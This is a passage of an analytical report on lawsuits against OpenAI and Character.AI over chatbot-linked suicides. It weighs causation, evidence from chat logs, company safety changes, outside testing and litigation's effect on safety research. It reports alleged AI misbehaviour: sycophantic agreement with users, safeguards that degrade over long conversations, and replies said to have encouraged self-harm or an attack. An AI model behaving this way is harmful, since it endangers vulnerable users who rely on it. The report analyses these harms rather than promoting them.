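Smokers get lung cancer at about 20 times the rate of people who have never smoked, so the probability that smoking caused a given smoker's lung cancer is about 95% (19/20). A civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, so statistics alone are enough only when the risk at least doubles. If heavy chatbot use raised the risk of suicide by 10%, the probability that it caused a given heavy user's suicide would be about 9% (0.1/1.1). Nobody has yet reliably measured how much it changes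 the risk. Families suing OpenAI therefore have to prove causation mainly from the details of one person's life, as the first Los Angeles plaintiff did against Meta and YouTube.

The evidence that the companies knew of the danger is promising but untested. The Raines say OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet nothing stopped the conversations. An automated flag is weaker evidence than a memo in which an executive acknowledges a danger, because the flag may not have been seen by anyone at the company. The tobacco documents also showed that companies privately accepted what they publicly denied. OpenAI has openly discussed some of its model's failings, which makes it harder to prove deception but easier to show that the company knew of a risk.

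Benefits matter more in the chatbot cases than they did for tobacco. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in February 2026, for purposes that include learning new skills and navigating health care. In California, a jury can find a design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater. The benefits that count are those of the disputed feature, so OpenAI would have to explain what users gain from a chatbot that agrees with them too readily, which is much harder than defending ChatGPT as a whole.

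A settlement may not reach far when there are few defendants. The four main defendants in the social media litigation are Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok (Bloomberg Law, *Silicon Valley Mass Tort Cases to Highlight 2026 Trial Schedule*, 2025). Most chatbot suits name only OpenAI. If OpenAI alone accepted strict limits, some of the users most at risk could switch to a competitor, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. States would then need something like the conditions in Meta's settlement that depend on its rivals.

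The speech problem hardly arose with cigarettes and pills, because chemicals caused the injuries. Any injury a chatbot causes comes through words, so the chatbot suits are legally closest to the social media cases. They are harder in one respect, because lawyers could attack infinite scroll without attacking any particular post, while a chatbot's sycophancy consists entirely of what it says. Age checks, parental controls and limits on session length are easier to defend as rules about design.

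Some fixes, such as a warning or a parental alert, cost OpenAI far less than lower sales cost a cigarette company. But other fixes could hurt users, as sudden cuts to opioid doses hurt patients. A chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide will also cut off people who were helped by talking, and may do so when they need it most. A model that responded well throughout a long conversation would not have to cut them off. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as conversations get longer, and a court cannot order a reliable solution that engineers have not found.

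### A record of every word

Chat logs give plaintiffs a kind of evidence that no earlier plaintiffs had. A transcript records when a user first mentioned suicide, what the chatbot replied, and whether its replies changed as the user's condition got worse. It can also show what the user was like before the conversations began to go wrong. A smoker could not show a jury what each cigarette had done to her lungs, and a teenager can rarely reconstruct years of an Instagram feed.

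The company can also use the chat logs in its defense. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals comes from Adam's chats, and OpenAI accuses the Raines of quoting selected passages without enough context. It submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, citing their sensitivity. The full logs may be fairer to both sides than excerpts in a complaint, but they contain Adam's private thoughts, and he can no longer consent to their release.

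Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on this conflict in the Tumbler Ridge cases. On December 3, 2026, she ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations on December 8, except for passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages. Corley found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. She also noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Much of the material had already appeared in the press, so her decision may have been easier than it would be in a case about an unknown teenager.

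Even a complete log can't show what the user would have done if the chatbot had answered differently, which is the hardest question. It also can't show why the model gave a particular reply. To learn that, plaintiffs need OpenAI's training records, its instructions to the model and its internal tests, which they can get only through discovery.

### A model that OpenAI has retired

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT 21 months later, in February 2026. The removal came ten days after the San Francisco judge grouped the cases, all of which Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes as arising from GPT-4o. By contrast, Purdue sold the original OxyContin for 14 years before changing its design, and cigarette makers kept selling much the same product while they fought their lawsuits.

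Retiring GPT-4o doesn't cancel any claim for compensation, because the claim depends on whether the model was defective when the user was talking to it. But it does complicate the evidence. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times under the same name, so the lawyers have to establish which version each person used. They also need OpenAI to have kept a working copy of that version, along with its hidden instructions and whatever it had stored about the user.

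If all that survives, experts could run a test that no tobacco plaintiff could have attempted. They could replay a real conversation up to a critical message, then generate 1,000 replies from the original model and 1,000 from a version with one feature changed. If the original gave 300 dangerous replies and the altered version gave five, the plaintiffs would have strong evidence that a safer design was available. OpenAI could use the same test to show that a dangerous reply was a rare accident. The test could not show how the person would have responded to a safer reply.

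Jurors may not always hear that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o. Courts usually bar plaintiffs from using a later improvement to prove negligence, so that companies aren't punished for fixing things. California's highest court held in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict product liability, which gives the Raines another reason to want ChatGPT treated as a product. OpenAI can reply that the retirement was not a safety measure. When it announced the change, it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

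Now that GPT-4o has been retired, an order to repair it would accomplish nothing. The Raines avoided most of this problem by asking for changes to ChatGPT, whichever model runs it, but OpenAI can argue that newer models have made those changes unnecessary. To get an order, the plaintiffs may have to show that these newer models, which did not exist when Adam died, are still dangerous. The states face less difficulty, because retiring a model does not retract OpenAI's public statements about it.

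## What have chatbot companies changed since they were sued?

Character.AI has barred minors from open-ended chats. OpenAI has added parental controls and software that estimates users' ages, and has changed how it handles people in distress. Most of these changes came soon after a lawsuit, but also soon after news reports, regulators' demands or proposed laws. The suits probably sped up several of the changes. The protections work unevenly. In an outside test published in October 2026, ChatGPT rarely alerted parents when a tester posing as a teenager talked about suicide.

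### Limits on minors

On the day Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI introduced measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day. The ban affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

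OpenAI responded to the Raines on the day they sued, August 26, 2025, though it did not mention the suit. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explained how the company's safeguards could fail. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its own rules. OpenAI promised to fix this and to introduce parental controls. A week later it set out a 120-day plan and said it was starting to send some conversations that showed acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which it said followed safety rules more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). It introduced the parental controls before the end of September.

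Since January 2026, OpenAI has also tried to identify minors who don't give their real age, using signals such as how long an account has existed and when it is usually active. If these signals suggest that a user is a minor, ChatGPT limits sexual roleplay, graphic violence and depictions of self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). In August 2026 the company combined these protections with study tools in a mode called ChatGPT for Teens. It also added parental notifications about eating disorders and told its models not to use romantic language with teenagers or encourage emotional dependence, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

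Meta tightened its chatbots' rules after Reuters revealed in August 2025 that internal guidelines had allowed "sensual" conversations with children. Within about two weeks, Meta said it would train the chatbots not to discuss romance, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers. In January 2026, shortly before its trial in New Mexico, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. In December 2025, Anthropic, which requires users of its chatbot Claude to be adults, described a detector that displays crisis resources when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide.

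Google has mostly defended its existing safeguards. A father sued it in early 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself. Google replied that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis hotline several times, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*.

### Looser rules for adults

OpenAI was also planning to relax some of its rules. In October 2025, less than two months after the Raines sued, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The company delayed this "adult mode" twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's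 *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

Age prediction was part of the same plan, and OpenAI presented it as a way to protect teenagers and also to "treat adults like adults." OpenAI later shelved adult mode, partly because of age prediction's error rate, according to *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). If the system had mistaken a 14-year-old for an adult, that child could have had sexual conversations with the chatbot.

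OpenAI expanded into medicine, where bad advice can kill, despite any caution the lawsuits produced. In January 2026 it announced ChatGPT Health, the personalized advice service that Sam Nelson's parents want paused. The Star reports that about 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages amount to roughly a million and half a million people a week, respectively.

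OpenAI also estimated that its latest changes had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide by 65% in real use, compared with the version of GPT-5 released in August. It counted a reply as unsatisfactory if it did not fully follow the company's guidelines, which is a broader category than dangerous advice. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so outsiders can't work out how many bad replies remain. If 1% of the million people showing suicidal intent still received a dangerous reply each week, that would be 10,000 people.

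The company also had automated graders score replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type, and had clinicians compare the new model's replies with those of GPT-4o.

| Type of conversation | Acceptable replies, earlier GPT-5 (automated) | Acceptable replies, updated GPT-5 (automated) | Drop in undesired replies from GPT-4o (clinicians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suicide and self-harm** | 77% | 91% | 52% |
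| **Psychosis, mania and similar** | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| **Emotional reliance** | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled poorly. A new model would tend to do better on those cases even if it just made different mistakes. OpenAI also used the same written guidelines to train the model and to track its progress.

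The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians. They found a substantial improvement, but they agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they had been guessing at random.

OpenAI also reported "over 95% reliability" in long conversations, the setting in which it had admitted its safeguards could fail. It is unclear whether that means 95% of replies or 95% of whole conversations. If each reply had a 95% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance of getting through 20 replies without a failure would be

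0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Even so, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future releases, so the change could outlast any particular model.

### What outside testers found

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, then ran the same prompts again after ChatGPT for Teens launched. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

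The parental alerts often failed. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent, talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering one. Other conversations lasting up to an hour didn't trigger one either. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written by a member of the institute, reports four alerts in all, each on an account with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI disputed the findings and said alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. Fowler replies that the failures continued well after that.

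When clinical reviewers thought a reply should mention a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline 33% of the time before the launch and 23% afterward. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, but ChatGPT more often told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. A lower hotline rate isn't necessarily worse, since the Raines complained about perfunctory referrals in the middle of harmful conversations, but a drop in both hotline and professional referrals is harder to defend.

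OpenAI's age-detection software missed even obvious clues that a user was a minor. Over a week, testers using accounts registered to adults sent about 1,000 prompts, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework and eventually telling ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged this, but the software never moved the accounts to teen mode.

The institute tested the same kinds of account before and after the launch, which makes its comparison more useful than a single test. But OpenAI may have changed other things in the weeks between the tests, so the teen mode may not have caused the drop in referrals. The institute also takes money from some of the companies whose products it tests, though it says it keeps editorial control. Its testers were only posing as teenagers, and nobody has measured whether fewer real teenagers come to harm.

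Character.AI's ban depends on age checks too. While the company was preparing the ban, Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users only had to enter a date of birth, which they could easily make up. The company promised stronger checks, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that people were questioning how those checks would work, although child safety groups praised the ban.

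### What the changes cost users

Cutting off a teenager who depends on a chatbot may be dangerous. Before the Character.AI ban took effect, Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some young users might become more prone to self-harm or suicide if they lost their AI companions too quickly (KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*). The company gave them less than a month to adjust, under a temporary two-hour limit.

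OpenAI's rules can also leave a teenager with nobody to talk to. In September 2025 the company said that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with minors, and that OpenAI would alert parents or the authorities if it saw an imminent risk (The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users*). An alert could save a child whose parents didn't know anything was wrong, but a child whose parents are causing the distress may say nothing for fear that they will be told.

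Some adults have lost access to parts of ChatGPT because its age-detection software wrongly classified them as minors, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. They can restore access by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the image within seven days. OpenAI never receives the image, but it does receive a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also says that age verification is not available for every account.

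OpenAI could set the software to classify more users as minors, which would identify more 13-year-olds but also misclassify more adults. Each setting will please some critics and anger others. The threat of lawsuits pushes OpenAI toward misclassifying adults, much as it led opioid distributors to refuse legitimate orders.

### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

The best proof that a lawsuit caused a change would be a court order or a settlement that required it. No court has ordered any of these changes, and Character.AI's settlements are secret. Internal messages in which staff said a lawsuit led to a decision would be nearly as good, and discovery may still produce some. Without such evidence, a lawsuit deserves more credit if the change matches what the plaintiffs asked for, came before other pressure, and did not appear at similar companies that nobody had sued.

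The table lists each change, the events that came before it, and a grade for the evidence that a lawsuit helped cause it. "Strong" means the change probably would not have happened when it did without a lawsuit.

| Date | Change | What came before | Evidence for a suit's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2024** | Character.AI limits sexual chats with minors | Garcia's suit, the same day | Strong |
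| **August–September 2025** | OpenAI promises and launches parental controls | The Raines' suit, the same day as the promise; a warning to AI companies from 44 attorneys general the day before | Strong |
| **September–October 2025** | OpenAI changes how ChatGPT handles distress | The Raines' suit; earlier work with doctors | Moderate |
| **November 2025** | Character.AI bars minors from open-ended chats | Several suits; a federal inquiry; a new California law; a Senate bill | Moderate |
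| **January 2026** | OpenAI introduces age prediction | More suits; the federal inquiry; plans for adult mode | Moderate |
| **February 2026** | OpenAI retires GPT-4o | A court order grouping the suits; falling use of the model | Weak |
| **March 2026** | OpenAI shelves adult mode | Objections from staff, advisers and investors | Weak |
| **August 2026** | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit; the 42-state subpoena | Moderate |

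Of OpenAI's changes, the parental controls have the strongest evidence linking them to a lawsuit. The Raines asked for them, and the company promised them on the day of the suit. OpenAI also said it had planned to wait until its next major update to publish more about users in distress, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to publish sooner. But the suit and the news coverage of Adam's death came at the same time, so it is impossible to say which worried the company more.

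OpenAI was already working on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress before the Raines sued in August. It had consulted more than 90 doctors, and it said GPT-5, released earlier that month, gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The suit probably made this work more urgent, but OpenAI would have done some of it anyway.

Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons for banning minors, and did not mention the suits (SiliconANGLE). A company in litigation has good reason not to say that a lawsuit made it fix its product. But regulators and lawmakers were also putting pressure on chatbot companies. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children. California had just passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have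 a procedure for suicidal users. The day before Character.AI announced the ban, two senators announced a bill to keep minors away from AI companions. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the ban to both lawmakers and lawsuits.

GPT-4o is the weakest example of a change caused by lawsuits. OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, before any family had sued the company over a death, and brought it back within days because users protested. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI less willing to keep GPT-4o, but the company had already wanted to replace it. In April 2025, OpenAI had also withdrawn an overly flattering version of the model within a few days, after complaints from users but no lawsuit.

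OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, the day the states' trial against Meta began in Oakland. The company had already been developing the product's components for a year, so the shared date doesn't prove that legal pressure prompted the launch.

Lawsuits can also influence companies indirectly, by adding to pressure from government. After the Raines sued, the attorneys general of California and Delaware cited Adam's death in a letter to OpenAI, a federal trade commissioner described it when explaining the September orders, and his father testified to the Senate. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* presents these as early effects of the case. The center advised the family's lawyers, so it has an interest in crediting the suit, but a complaint full of quotations from a chatbot gives officials something specific to act on. If the suit helped start the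 inquiries, treating them as a rival explanation for the companies' changes understates the suit's effect.

According to The Star, when Meetali Jain urged Sam Nelson's parents to sue, she cited Character.AI's ban as proof that a lawsuit could achieve what publicity had not. At Meta, however, publicity from the Reuters story produced a change within weeks. Lawsuits may also have contributed, because Meta was already facing suits over children's safety and could see what was happening to its competitors.

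### Money, insurance and investors

The private suits are still small relative to the companies' revenue. No court has yet ordered OpenAI to pay damages over a user's death, and Character.AI and Google have not disclosed what they paid. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, or about $55 million a day. If 30 families each won $6 million, the sum a Los Angeles jury awarded against Meta and YouTube, the $180 million total would equal a little over three days of that revenue.

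Claims that multiply a fixed sum by many violations are more threatening. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case in which authors could claim damages for each of hundreds of thousands of books. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1, opening path to a possible trillion-dollar IPO* reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at roughly $47 billion a year in May 2026. At that rate, the settlement equaled about 12 days of revenue. States can also seek a fixed sum per violation under consumer protection law. At the $5,000 per violation that New Mexico won from Meta, a million violations would cost OpenAI $5 billion.

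Insurance can weaken the pressure of a lawsuit because the insurer pays, or strengthen it if the insurer charges risky companies more or refuses to cover them. Insurers have begun to limit their cover for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for injuries involving generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a much broader exclusion. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A business without cover may demand that its AI supplier promise to pay any claims, which moves the cost back to the developer.

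Anthropic has made promises of that kind with no upper limit, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Its insurance did not fully cover the copyright settlement. The company has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause losses greater than the whole insurance industry could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers therefore can't be relied on to price the largest risks, though they could still ask for better protection against the smaller harms in the current suits.

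Anthropic gave these warnings because a company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose the risks to its business. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in its October 2026 filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). OpenAI, valued at $852 billion according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, filed confidentially for its own IPO in June, a few days before news broke of the states' subpoena. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, reports that the company promised to respond "constructively."

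A planned stock market listing gives plaintiffs some leverage, since an unresolved suit may lower the price investors will pay, and shareholders can sue if a company hides a serious problem. But the company only has to disclose the risk. It can describe a danger at length without changing the product, and the description then helps protect it from shareholder suits. Investors seem to have influenced a product decision in only one of the cases here, OpenAI's shelving of adult mode, and OpenAI was also turning from consumer experiments toward business customers at the time.

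## Do lawsuits expose safety research or discourage it?

Lawsuits have both exposed safety research and discouraged it. They made public millions of internal documents from tobacco, opioid and social media companies, including research the companies had kept to themselves. They also gave company lawyers a reason to stop research before an opponent could use it. In 1984 Philip Morris closed a laboratory that was working on a safer substitute for nicotine, and the scientist in charge was told that his work did not fit the industry's position in court. AI labs publish far more about the dangers of their products than cigarette makers did, and there is no good evidence yet that lawsuits have made the labs publish less.

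### What the archives revealed

Minnesota's case against the tobacco companies went to trial in 1998 and settled that May, before a verdict. *Decades of Deceit* (1999), an account by the state's lawyers, calls the settlement unprecedented in how much it made the companies disclose. The national tobacco settlement followed six months later, and the foundation it created paid for a public library of the companies' documents at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The companies supplied 40 million pages to start it, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

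Alexander and Tasker (2024), in *The Opioid Industry Documents Archive*, count more than 1,100 publications based on the tobacco collection. Researchers found scientific results that the companies had hidden and identified industry-funded groups that lobbied regulators. In 2000 a World Health Organization committee used the documents to describe how cigarette companies had tried to undermine its work. The global tobacco treaty adopted in 2003 requires governments to protect health policy from the industry. *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* credits the documents with helping to bring about the treaty. Governments had other reasons to sign it, since the science on smoking had been clear for decades, but the documents probably contributed a good deal to the clause on industry interference.

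UCSF and Johns Hopkins University opened a similar archive for opioids in March 2021. A year later they added 1.4 million documents from Mallinckrodt, a large maker of generic opioids (Kurtzman 2022, *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker*). Mallinckrodt presented itself as a leader in keeping its drugs off the illegal market. Over nine years it filled 53 million orders for controlled drugs and flagged 37,817 as suspicious, but it stopped and reported only 33. Alexander, who directs the archive with Tasker, has worked as a paid expert for opioid plaintiffs, but the files are public, so others can check the figures.

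The opioid archive opened nine years after prescribing peaked. If an archive of AI companies' documents took that long to open, it would cover models that nobody had used for years.

The social media documents came out sooner. In November 2025, plaintiffs' filings described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the research firm Nielsen measured what happened when people stopped using Facebook or Instagram. According to the filings, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing it. Meta disputed the plaintiffs' account (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025) and said the study's method was flawed. It may have been, since people who know they have quit Facebook may feel better simply because they expect to. If Meta had published the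 study, other researchers could have judged its method. In March 2026, jurors in New Mexico watched Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answer questions about what the company had learned from its own research on young users (Lee, Associated Press, 2026).

### What stays sealed

The public never sees most of what a company hands over in discovery. The two sides usually exchange documents under a protective order, which bars the plaintiffs from sharing the documents and often requires them to return or destroy everything when the case ends. A document may become public when a lawyer files it in court or shows it to a jury, but the company can ask the judge to seal it. In Los Angeles, Judge Kuhl let plaintiffs display social media companies' internal documents at a hearing before she had ruled on sealing them. The companies' lawyers objected repeatedly, according to Bloomberg Government's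 *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*.

A secret settlement also keeps other families from learning what similar claims are worth, and can stop the plaintiffs' lawyers from warning anyone about what they found. In 2015 Kentucky settled with Purdue for $24 million and agreed to destroy its copies of millions of pages. The health news site STAT asked the courts to release the papers left in the court file, including testimony by Richard Sackler, and got them more than three years later.

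A settlement can also require publication. The consulting firm McKinsey paid $573 million over its work for opioid makers, and the terms led to the release of more than 114,000 documents (India Education Diary's *UCSF: New Documents Show McKinsey’s Role in Opioid Epidemic*). A state can trade money for disclosure more easily than a bereaved family can. Character.AI's settlements with Megan Garcia and other families are secret, so the public record of the first chatbot death case consists mostly of her allegations and a few preliminary rulings. But states don't always insist on openness, and they accepted confidential audits from Meta.

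Some secrecy is justified. A suicidal teenager's conversations are private, and publishing a lab's full tests of whether a model can help build a weapon might help someone build one. Judges can remove such passages and release the rest, as Judge Corley did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats.

### Lawyers in the laboratory

Victor DeNoble joined Philip Morris in 1980 to help find a substitute for nicotine that would affect the brain in the same way without harming the heart. *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, his sworn account, says his laboratory tested several hundred compounds and found one that looked promising. The laboratory also found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, a standard sign that a drug may be addictive. When a senior executive visited in November 1983 and asked whether this meant nicotine was addictive, a company lawyer told DeNoble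 not to answer. Five months later the company shut the laboratory and told him to kill the animals.

Philip Morris also refused to let DeNoble publish most of his work, even after he left. The only study that managers encouraged him to publish had found no withdrawal effects in rats. An outside lawyer had already warned the company in July 1983 that nicotine research was "ill advised from a litigation point of view," according to *1980 – 1999 Cigarette Marketers Try to Hold On*, an online exhibit by the Medical University of South Carolina. In 1994 Philip Morris denied suppressing the results (Los Angeles Times (1994)).

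R.J. Reynolds's main outside law firm described similar control in a 104-page memo in 1985. In the mid-1970s a company scientist discovered how to remove carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke, but lawyers would not let him publish. The Los Angeles Times' *RJR Lawyers Quashed Research, Memo Says* reports that he believed the lawyers feared the discovery would force the company to adopt a safer but expensive process. The company's chief lawyer replied that a business facing hundreds of plaintiffs' lawyers would naturally involve its own lawyers.

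The memo became public only because a Minnesota judge applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes confidentiality from legal advice that a client used to commit a crime or fraud. The strongest evidence came after the nine-month racketeering trial, when Judge Kessler found that lawyers had told scientists "what research they should and should not undertake." Mooney quotes the passage at length in *Seven Days to Go*.

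Smokers were losing almost every lawsuit when Philip Morris closed DeNoble's laboratory. The company could have seen the research as a threat even without expecting large payouts, because one strong document might have been enough to end its winning record.

### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, leaked the company's internal research on teenagers. That year Zuckerberg wrote in an email that recent events had made him consider changing how Meta studied social issues, and he contrasted its approach with Apple's. Staff discussed outsourcing the most sensitive research or disbanding some teams, but favored centralizing that research (Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research*).

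Six current and former researchers said in September 2025 that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed their work, according to PhilSTAR Life's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). One of them, Jason Sattizahn, who studied virtual reality, told a Senate panel that he had found emotional and psychological harm to users, especially women, and that Meta then demanded he stop gathering such data (Roll Call, 2025). Meta replied that the researchers had "stitched together" a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that it had never imposed a blanket ban on research about children under 13. Cayce Savage, another of the six, rejects that reply in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025).

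The most direct evidence comes from four internal Meta documents in a consumer protection suit by the District of Columbia. Judge Yvonne Williams read them privately and described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* on October 23, 2025. In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use the findings. Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on mental health harms because of the lawsuits against Meta. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, after the federal cases had begun.

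Williams applied the crime-fraud exception. She found probable cause to suspect misconduct but did not decide whether any had occurred. Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*) and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings.

In January 2026 two California judges considered the same documents and refused to apply the exception. The federal judge had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and noted that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, quotes both rulings. In July the District's highest court let Williams's order stand, finding no "clear and indisputable error," which is a much weaker endorsement than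 agreeing with her (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

The Los Angeles ruling matters most for future research. It lets lawyers advise a company confidentially on what to study next and whether to publish, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. A company can therefore face severe penalties for shredding a damaging study, but usually faces none for canceling it beforehand. Plaintiffs can tell the jury that the research doesn't exist, but they can't find out whether a lawyer advised against it.

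### When not looking is cheapest

Suppose an AI lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its widely used chatbot has a serious flaw. A study would cost $2 million and a repair $20 million. If the flaw exists and the lab never looks for it, the lab expects to pay injured users $30 million. Their losses would be far greater, but many would never sue, and others couldn't prove what caused their injuries.

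If the lab finds and repairs the flaw, it prevents new injuries, but people it has already hurt can use the study as evidence. Say they would recover $10 million if the lab kept the study private and $15 million if it published, because more of them would learn that they had a claim. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

not looking: 0.2 × 30 = 6

repairing privately: 2 + 0.2 × (20 + 10) = 8

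publishing and repairing: 2 + 0.2 × (20 + 15) = 9

The lab saves money by not looking for the flaw. It would be even worse off if it found the flaw and didn't fix it, because a jury that saw the study could add punitive damages. With these figures, the study makes financial sense only if the lab expects an undiscovered flaw to cost it more than $40 million.

Which choice is cheapest depends on the legal rules. A safe harbor protects a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. The one assumed in the table cuts the $15 million to $5 million if the lab publishes its results and repairs the flaw. The table is also based on the assumption that the expected payout for an undiscovered flaw would double to $60 million if courts treated a missing test as negligence.

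| Rule | Not looking | Repairing privately | Publishing and repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary liability** | **$6 million** | $8 million | $9 million |
| **Safe harbor only** | **$6 million** | $8 million | $7 million |
| **Duty to test, with a $5 million fine** | $11 million | **$8 million** | $9 million |
| **Missing test counts as negligence** | $12 million | **$8 million** | $9 million |
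| **Missing test counts as negligence, plus safe harbor** | $12 million | $8 million | **$7 million** |

A safe harbor alone won't get a lab to run a study if it would rather not know the result. Under a duty to test alone, the lab runs the study but keeps the result private, and it may choose a test too weak to find anything. In this example, the lab publishes only when it faces a penalty for not testing and has legal protection for disclosing what it finds. A law could also require publication.

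American courts have somewhat reduced the legal advantage a company gets from not studying its product's dangers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and must test it. But a plaintiff generally still has to show what a test would have found, which is hard if the company never ran it. Strict liability also makes ignorance less useful, because a company can owe compensation for a defect it didn't know about.

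A safe harbor also has a drawback, since people hurt before the repair lose some of their best evidence. Congress accepted a similar tradeoff in 2005, when it made some hospital safety reviews confidential so that staff would report mistakes. But that law protects hospitals that keep the reviews private, while the safe harbor in the table rewards a lab for publishing.

A lab is more tempted to avoid research once millions of people are using its product, as was the case for Meta. Before release, the flaw has not hurt anyone, so the lab would pay only for the study and a possible repair. The expected total is $6 million, which is no more than the cost of not looking.

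### What AI labs publish

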